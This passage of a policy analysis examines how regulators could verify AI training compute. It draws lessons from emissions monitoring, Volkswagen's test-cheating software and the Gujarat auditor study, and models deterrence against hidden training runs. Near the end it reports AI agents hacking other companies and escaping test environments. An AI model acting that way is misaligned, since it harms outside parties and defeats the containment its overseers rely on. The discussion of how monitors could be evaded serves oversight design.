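Many power stations have continuous emissions monitors, instruments that sample the gas in a chimney and record how much pollution it contains. The American Acid Rain Program has used them since the mid-1990s to enforce limits on sulphur dioxide. Each plant needs an allowance for every ton it emits and can buy allowances from other plants. The operator calibrates the monitor daily, has it tested regularly against a separate reference method, and sends hourly readings to the Environmental Protection Agency every quarter.

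A plant without enough allowances automatically owes a penalty for each excess ton. Congress set the penalty at $2,000 per ton in 1990 and linked it to inflation. The plant must also make up the shortfall from its future allowances. During most of the 1990s an allowance cost less than $200, so buying allowances was much cheaper than paying the penalty. The EPA reported full compliance in 1995, the first year. That figure comes from the plants' own monitors, so it could have missed some cheating, but the reference tests and fuel records made large-scale falsification hard to hide.

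Operators also have little to gain from switching a monitor off. The rules require the plant to fill gaps in its readings with estimates that become more pessimistic as gaps become more frequent. In the worst case, it must assume the highest emissions it could produce.

The same rule would help with accelerators that stop logging. The regulator could assume that the chips ran at full speed for the 7 million unexplained chip-hours in the earlier example, which gives 2.5 × 10^25 operations instead of about 10^25. The developer would then have a strong reason to keep its logs complete.

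Similar instruments have worked less well under weaker enforcement. China required large coal plants to install continuous monitors, but for years the penalties for false data were small. *Quantifying Coal Power Plant Responses to Tighter SO2 Emissions Standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the monitors' readings with satellite measurements after stricter limits took effect in July 2014. Both showed that pollution had fallen overall, but in the regions with the toughest new limits, plants reported large reductions that the satellites did not confirm. The researchers suspected that some plants had falsified readings or left out bad ones. Plants in those regions presumably had the most reason to cheat because compliance cost the most, and the discrepancy was detected only because the plants did not control the satellites.

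### Volkswagen's approved software

Volkswagen cheated on American emissions tests without breaking a seal. In 2006, its engineers realised that a new diesel engine could not meet American limits on nitrogen oxides within the company's design and cost targets. They had software written that recognised an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. American regulators approved the cars based on laboratory tests, and Volkswagen sold them for seven years.

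| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | The first of these diesel cars go on sale in the United States |
| 2013 | West Virginia University tests three diesel cars on ordinary roads |
| May 2014 | The university's results show very high emissions from two of them, both Volkswagens |
| December 2014 | Volkswagen recalls about 500,000 American cars for a software update that it presents as a solution |
| May 2015 | California's air regulator retests updated cars and still finds high emissions |
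| 3 September 2015 | Volkswagen admits the deception to regulators |
| 18 September 2015 | The EPA announces the violation publicly |
| June 2016 | Volkswagen agrees to an American settlement worth up to $14.7 billion |
| January 2017 | It agrees to plead guilty to three crimes and pay a further $4.3 billion in penalties |
| June 2018 | German prosecutors fine it €1 billion |
| May 2025 | A German court convicts four former managers and engineers |

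The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, hired university researchers to measure emissions from diesel cars sold in America, which it expected to be cleaner than European ones. The researchers were not looking for fraud, but their measurements exposed Volkswagen's. They put portable analysers in three cars, drove them around California and took one as far as Seattle. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that it was achievable. The study cost less than $100,000.

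For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It confessed after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models without an explanation. According to the facts it accepted in its plea agreement, an employee had already told the Californian regulator about the software in August 2015, against management's instructions. About 40 employees deleted documents as the investigation approached. Dozens of people had therefore known enough to report the company, yet the secret lasted until outsiders produced measurements that Volkswagen could not explain.

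Volkswagen sold about 11 million cars worldwide with software that cheated emissions tests. Fines, settlements and buybacks had cost the company more than €30 billion by 2020. A penalty of that size would deter almost any firm that expected to be caught, so the people responsible must have thought discovery was unlikely or not thought about it much. Some of them went to prison, but the company is still one of the world's largest carmakers.

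Tamper evidence would not have exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. Each car ran the software Volkswagen had released, so a hash would have matched the company's reference value, and a seal on the engine computer would have shown no tampering. Seals and firmware measurement detect changes to an approved design, so they cannot reveal deceit that was built into the design before its approval.

The risk that a developer will cheat through its AI chips' firmware depends on who writes that firmware. Volkswagen controlled the software that governed its cars' emissions. A developer that buys accelerators from Nvidia would have to persuade Nvidia to help it cheat, because it does not control their firmware. Developers that design their own accelerators, as Google does, are much closer to Volkswagen's position. For these firms, the regulator needs independent experts to read the firmware as well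 as check its hash.

It also needs a version of the road test, in which a regulator measures the developer's ordinary work, unannounced, with equipment that the developer does not control. Running a job of known size on a few accelerators and checking their counters would be a weaker test, because firmware that recognised the job could count it correctly and under-report everything else. Electricity meters can already do some of the independent measurement, though not precisely enough to replace the chips' own counts.

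### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Independent measurement helps only if the person measuring has an incentive to report accurately. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and could switch to another. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when those incentives change.

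Under the old rules, the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories could reportedly buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years:

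- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of about 24,000 that the other factories reported paying.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

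To compare the two systems, the engineers also rechecked some factories in the unchanged group. The last two rows of the table below cover particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gas.

| Measure | Factory chose and paid | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29 per cent | About 5 per cent |
| Particulate readings reported just below the limit | 73 per cent | 39 per cent |
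| The same, according to the independent rechecks | 19 per cent | 14 per cent |

"Just below" means 75 to 100 per cent of the limit. In the unchanged group, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the particulate limit, but the rechecks found 59 per cent above it. The auditors had apparently chosen figures that would pass without attracting attention.

Factories under the new system also cut their emissions, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest ones cut the most. The regulator already punished serious violations, and in the year before the study it had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten. More reliable reports therefore put the dirtiest factories at greater risk of punishment.

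False reports became much rarer but did not disappear. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better people. Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each change contributed, because they introduced most of them together. They argue that the changes support one another, because a higher fee alone would not stop a factory from bribing its auditor, and rechecks alone would leave auditors who wanted to be hired again with a reason to be lenient. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

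Random rechecks are probably the easiest part to copy for AI chips. If an inspector overlooks torn seals on ten servers and a second team revisits one server in five soon afterwards, there is an 89 per cent chance that the team will visit at least one of those ten. Rechecks matter even in a well-run system like Canada's, because private technicians there took over inspections that government staff used to do.

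A regulator could also look for suspicious clustering in the developer's reports. Several training runs declared at between 7.5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations would justify further checks, although a developer may legitimately plan its runs to stay under the threshold. Some of the Gujarat factories could likewise have kept their pollution just under the limit, and the rechecks were needed to show that most had not.

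### How far the comparison holds for AI developers

The methods used in other regulated industries apply to AI chips better than the statistics do, because the methods don't depend on what an instrument measures. A regulator can require a log wherever settings can be changed remotely, make pessimistic assumptions about missing data, and pay its inspectors from a common fund.

Because there are few AI developers, a regulator can inspect each one often but has little data for finding patterns across them. European officers check fewer than one working day in twenty, while a regulator with a handful of developers could visit every one each quarter. But Canada calculated its failure rate from more than 100,000 devices a year, and the Gujarat study could compare hundreds of factories. A developer may carry out only a few very large training runs a year. If two out of five are just below the threshold,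 chance and honest planning are both reasonable explanations. The regulator will therefore have to investigate individual cases in depth.

The incentives to cheat also differ. A petrol station gains only a few cents at a time and has to keep cheating, which gives inspectors many chances to notice. A secret training run could give a developer most of its benefit within a month. Volkswagen's cheating, the closest case in size, took seven years to come to light. Fines under current AI laws may be small compared with the value of a leading model, whereas the American sulphur penalty was more than ten times the cost of complying.

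Most of all, chip regulators lack experience. NIST introduced its sealing categories for fuel pumps in 1993 and had amended them six times by 2022. Nobody yet knows how often a seal breaks by accident in an AI data centre, or how often inspectors would notice a forged one. Chip regulators may not have decades to revise their rules. Petrie and Aarne wanted hardware protections ready for large-scale use by 2027, because companies planned to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030 and might still use them for AI development long afterwards.

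## When profit outweighs the expected penalty

However good the seals on its servers are, a developer has a reason to hide a training run if the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Penalties deter hiding when p × F ≥ G, where p is the chance of a penalty, F is the firm's loss if it is penalized and G is the gain from hiding the run. Rough values for 2026 suggest that European fines could deter hiding even when the gain is fairly large, while the fines in American state laws alone could deter it only when the gain is very small.

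### What a hidden run could be worth

Suppose the developer in the example has a turnover of $40 billion a year, a plausible figure for one of the largest AI developers in 2026. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The developer pays for this computing whether or not it reports the run.

Most of the gain comes from time. After receiving a report, a regulator may ask questions, order tests or press for a later release, and a developer that stays silent can start selling sooner. O'Gara and colleagues describe strong competitive pressure to release products quickly, which may lead companies to skimp on assessing risks. A simple estimate of the gain is

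G = turnover × extra revenue from the new model (as a share) × profit margin × weeks gained / 52 + safety work avoided

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks gained | 2 | 7 | 26 |
| Extra revenue from the new model | 5 per cent | 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Profit margin on that revenue | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Safety work avoided | $10 million | $30 million | $50 million |
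| Gain | About $50 million | About $300 million | About $2.05 billion |

All the inputs are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on the number of weeks. A bare duty to report would hardly delay anyone, because a firm can send the report and carry on training. The gain under such a rule is probably close to the low figure or below it. The other two columns fit a rule under which a report can lead to weeks or months of testing before release.

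Hiding a run also costs money, represented by C in the longer condition C + p × F ≥ G. Evading Kimpson and colleagues' electricity monitor took 93 to 267 per cent more computation. At that rate, hiding a $140 million run would add between $130 million and $370 million to its cost, enough to cancel much or all of the middle gain. The developer would pay this only if somebody were monitoring its electricity.

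### What the law can take away

| Law | In force in December 2026? | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026 | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 (California) | Yes, since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | No, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |

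False chip evidence would break European law. Providers must notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, and the annex reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* also requires them to document the computation used in training, the training time and the energy consumed. If the developer reported a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations as 9 × 10^25, it would still be declaring a model far above the European threshold of 10^25, so its offence would be false documentation rather than failure to notify.

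The July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page allows fines for negligent as well as deliberate breaches, and for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. A developer that repeated its false figures in such an answer would therefore commit a further offence.

California's law is much narrower because it doesn't require developers to report training runs. SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. It also forbids large developers from lying about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. A falsified chip log would break the law only indirectly. For example, if a developer's framework promised a risk assessment for every model above 10^26 operations, a secret run without one would breach the framework.

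New York's amended RAISE Act has nearly the same prohibitions. Its text, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also requires a large developer to have a current disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model in the state. But the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, and the extra penalty for leaving false information in it is $1,000 a day.

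Both states have a way to introduce chip evidence later. When New York's new AI office writes regulations, it may consider additional reporting requirements, which could include compute figures. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify which firms and models the law covers.

Legislators in both states chose low ceilings after considering higher ones. California cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York's original ceilings were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes an earlier California bill that capped penalties at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. On a $140 million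 run, those caps would have been $14 million and $42 million.

### A $300 million temptation

In the middle estimate, the developer has a turnover of $40 billion and would gain $300 million. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $1.2 billion, four times the gain, so the developer loses on average if the chance of a penalty is above 25 per cent.

A $1 million fine cannot by itself deter this firm, because the firm would keep $299 million of its gain even if detection were certain. California would have to prove 300 separate violations to take the full $300 million.

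Besides a fine, a penalty can include lost sales, because the AI Act lets the Commission have a model withdrawn from the European market. The table assumes that Europe provides a fifth of the developer's revenue and that half of this revenue is profit, so three months without European sales would cost the developer $1 billion in profit.

| What the developer loses | F | Detection probability needed |
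|---|---|---|
| One $1 million fine | $1 million | No probability is enough |
| A quarter of the maximum European fine | $300 million | 100 per cent |
| The maximum European fine | $1.2 billion | 25 per cent |
| The maximum fine and three months of European sales | $2.2 billion | 14 per cent |
| All of that and contracts worth $500 million in profit | $2.7 billion | 11 per cent |

The Commission could realistically impose the reduced fine in the second row. It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of an offence and keep the fine proportionate, so it might treat false paperwork about a harmless model leniently.

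No government yet licenses training runs, but a developer that needed a licence could lose far more than $1.2 billion if it had to stop training. Damage to its reputation is harder to estimate. Customers who use a model to write code may not care how many operations went into training it, but government departments and banks may care more, especially if their contracts require suppliers to obey the law.

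Criminal liability would put pressure on the people who make the decision. Article 101 provides for fines on companies, and the penalties in both state laws are civil, so managers' main criminal risk would come from general laws, such as those against fraud. A manager who expects a $5 million bonus from an early release and sees a 5 per cent chance of prison would be deterred only if avoiding prison is worth more than $100 million to them. If the chance is 25 per cent, the threshold falls to $20 million.

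### How often companies get caught

No one has measured how often false training records are detected, so the nearest evidence comes from other kinds of corporate fraud. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors and came under closer scrutiny, which exposed hidden frauds. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) compares these clients with other companies and estimates that only about a third of frauds at large American companies are normally detected.

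Price-fixing may be even harder to detect. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing: The Probability of Getting Caught*, estimated that American authorities had at most a 13 to 17 per cent chance of catching a particular cartel in any given year.

Once the fraud is found, the offence must still be proved and traced to the firm, and a penalty imposed. The first two rows below use an assumed 90 per cent chance of success for each of these three steps. The last row uses the lower illustrative figures given earlier for a firmware flaw.

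| How the developer cheats | Chance of discovery | p | Expected loss from a $1.2 billion fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a method as hard to find as the average corporate fraud | 33 per cent | 0.24 | $290 million |
| By opening servers with 32,000 H100s, when inspectors check ten chips at random | 98 per cent | 0.71 | $860 million |
| By exploiting a firmware flaw | 30 per cent | 0.07 | $80 million |

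At the ordinary rate of detection, even the maximum European fine gives an expected penalty slightly below the $300 million gain. Random inspections of sealed servers would raise the expected penalty to almost three times the gain. Inspections would do little against a firmware flaw, for which the fine would have to be about $4.4 billion for the expected penalty to match the gain.

### How developers have met their duties so far

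Frontier developers have had enforceable duties for too short a time for us to measure usefully how often they comply. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone under them for another year.

The first test of enforcement of the EU's AI rules began in October 2026, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). It concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked other companies. Reuters reported in December that both firms had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments. By 6 December the Commission was assessing the firms' replies to its questions and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

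Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Some argue that the Act's research exemption applies to such testing. A developer that trained a large model in secret and never released it could make the same argument, which the Commission would have to defeat before collecting a fine.

California has moved faster. In August, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into an incident in which OpenAI's models affected the AI company Hugging Face. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company on 15 November.

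The California Department of Justice alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state also calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). No court had ruled on these accusations by early December. SB 53 leaves other laws in force, so its $1 million cap does not limit what the state can seek under those laws.

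The two cases suggest that authorities will act against leading developers, at least when the harm is visible. They are a poor guide to how often hidden training runs would be discovered, because a secret run, unlike a hack, has no obvious victim to complain. Both cases also concern the conduct of AI agents, not false compute figures. The EU's Joint Research Centre has published work on the difficulty of verifying declared and undeclared runs in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*.

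### What weakens the threat

Fines linked to turnover do little to deter a firm with almost no sales. A new laboratory with $5 billion from investors could easily afford a run of 10^26 operations, but the Commission could fine it at most €15 million. The main penalties in California and New York would not apply to it, since both states reserve them for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

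Fast growth has a similar effect, because the European ceiling depends on turnover in the preceding financial year. If the developer's turnover had tripled to $40 billion in a year, a fine based on the earlier figure could not exceed $400 million. The chance of a penalty would then have to be at least 75 per cent to deter a $300 million gain.

A firm close to bankruptcy can be fined more than it has left to lose. If the developer has $200 million left, a $1.2 billion fine deters it no more than a $200 million fine. A secret run that might save the company could then look worthwhile even if discovery were likely.

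Managers may collect their rewards long before anyone discovers the offence. A manager might receive a bonus for an early release within months, and may have sold their shares and left by the time investigators come. In the Volkswagen case, the German convictions of 2025 came 17 years after the first of the cars went on sale in America.

Slow proceedings also weaken the deterrent. The Commission must send the firm its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If the firm pays four years after the offence and could have earned 15 per cent a year on the money in the meantime, a $1.2 billion fine is equivalent to about $690 million at the time of the offence. The probability of detection needed to deter the firm therefore rises from 25 to 44 per cent.

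A developer in a race may expect that having a leading model would make it too important to punish. If it thinks there is an even chance of this, the probability of detection needed to deter it doubles to 50 per cent. If the prize is worth the high estimate of $2.05 billion, the maximum European fine would not deter it even if detection were certain.

Governments can weaken deterrence without changing fines. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer may reasonably hope that a court will strike down a state's law before the state can collect a penalty.

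Suspicion of rivals can push an otherwise honest firm towards cheating. O'Gara and colleagues warn that companies that suspect competitors of breaking the rules may fear falling behind, and all of them may end up racing ahead. The gain from cheating, G, then includes the profit the firm would lose to rivals by staying honest. If that profit is $400 million, G rises from $300 million to $700 million, and the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises to 58 per cent. A regulator can reduce this fear by inspecting every large developer and publishing the results, so that each firm knows its rivals have passed the same checks.

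### Choosing a remedy

These problems need different remedies. The costs below are rough estimates, and the times for legal changes are based on two recent laws. SB 53 applied about a year after its introduction in January 2025. The RAISE Act will apply about 18 months after its passage in June 2025, going by the dates in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| Remedy | Cost | Time | When to use it |
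|---|---|---|---|
| More inspections | A few million dollars a year | Months | Physical tampering is likely to go unnoticed |
| Turnover-based fines | Little, apart from court cases | 1 to 1.5 years | A solvent firm could gain more than the maximum fine |
| Personal liability | Investigations and trials | 1 to 1.5 years, then years for each trial | Managers benefit while shareholders pay |
| Rewards for informants | A share of each fine | 1 to 1.5 years | Cheating leaves little trace in the hardware |
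| A bond posted in advance | About $30 million a year for a $600 million bond | 1 to 1.5 years | The firm has few sales, may go bankrupt or can delay payment |
| Tamper-resistant chips | New hardware across the whole fleet | 5.5 to 8 years | Penalties cannot work or come too late to prevent serious harm |

More inspections are the cheapest first step if the regulator already has a right of entry. Ten inspectors at $250,000 each would cost $2.5 million a year, about 0.2 per cent of the maximum European fine in the example. But inspections cannot make up for a fine smaller than the gain, so California and New York would first need to raise their maximum fines. If either state set its maximum at 3 per cent of turnover, the developer would risk a fine of $1.2 billion instead of $1 million.

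Personal liability works best if it includes the return of bonuses, because prosecutors may struggle to prove what a senior manager knew. A law could make part of each bonus payable only after several years without a serious finding. The manager would then share the company's interest in passing later inspections. Withholding a bonus would also be quicker than a criminal trial.

Rewards for informants can improve detection where seals cannot. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the detected frauds in health care, where informants often receive a share of the money recovered under American law, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The industries differ in other ways too, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

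If 30 people know about a hidden run and a reward raises each person's chance of reporting it from 2 to 5 per cent, the chance that at least one reports it rises from 45 to 79 per cent. A reward of a tenth of a $1.2 billion fine would be $120 million, which could be very persuasive. It could also attract false accusations, but the regulator could test them against signed logs and seals.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers but does not pay them. Its protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so they probably exclude a technician who sees a colleague replace a seal. Employees outside this group are still protected by California's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protections, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

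A bond would suit the laboratory with $5 billion from investors and few sales. The laboratory would deposit $600 million before a large run and get it back after passing inspections for an agreed period. If it could earn 5 percentage points more by investing the money elsewhere, the bond would cost it $30 million a year. Because the regulator would already hold the money, it could collect the penalty for tampering even if the laboratory went bankrupt. A bond this large would exclude some honest newcomers, so its size should depend on the size of the planned run.

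Tamper-resistant chips come last because they take longest and affect every owner, including those who would never cheat. Ansari cites four years for sufficiently wide deployment, on top of the development time CNAS estimated, so work that began in December 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Fixing known firmware flaws is much quicker and worth doing under any system of penalties.

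The case for tamper-resistant chips is strongest if a single hidden run could do damage that no fine would repair. It is also strong if a developer stops caring about penalties, perhaps because it expects a decisive lead over its rivals or its government has promised to protect it. Warning signs for a regulator would include refused inspections, unexplained gaps in many logs, or fines that a firm treats as an ordinary business cost. In any of these cases, the developer is no longer a compliance-minded firm.

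### Chips beyond the law's reach

Fines, bonds and prison sentences only deter people whom a court can punish. If the developer's accelerators end up with a buyer in a country that ignores the court, F is zero and only the cost of tampering can deter misuse. The buyer can break every seal openly because no inspector will check them.

Chips have already reached such buyers in large numbers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites estimates that more than a million Nvidia chips, downgraded to comply with American export controls, have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. It adds that the American agency enforcing those controls lacks the staff and tools to follow chips through complex global supply chains.

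The problem becomes more urgent as more chips are lost. A thief with 1,000 H100s would need nearly eight years to complete 10^26 operations at 40 per cent of peak speed, so a register of chips and a fine for careless owners are probably enough. With 30,000 chips, the thief would need a little over three months. A regulator that allows exports on that scale needs protection that works without the buyer's cooperation.

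Location checks would be a quick first step. CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 trusted servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It also describes critics who argue that a state that controls its own networks could falsify the results. Many data centres have limited or no internet access, and large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that doesn't respond has not necessarily been smuggled.

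Another option is to make chips depend on regular licences. Petrie and Aarne think firmware may be able to add this requirement to existing accelerators, with the manufacturer or a regulator granting the licences. A stolen chip would become useless when its licence ran out. They caution that signed firmware does not fully resist physical attacks, so a well-equipped state might still bypass the restriction. For large exports to places that inspectors and courts cannot reach, licences would eventually need tamper-resistant hardware to enforce them.

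A foreign developer can also rent accelerators from an American cloud company without tampering with the hardware, so better seals would not help. CSIS recommends that cloud companies verify their customers' identities and monitor high-risk AI work, much as banks check customers to prevent illicit finance. The American company is subject to the courts and can be fined if it fails to make these checks.
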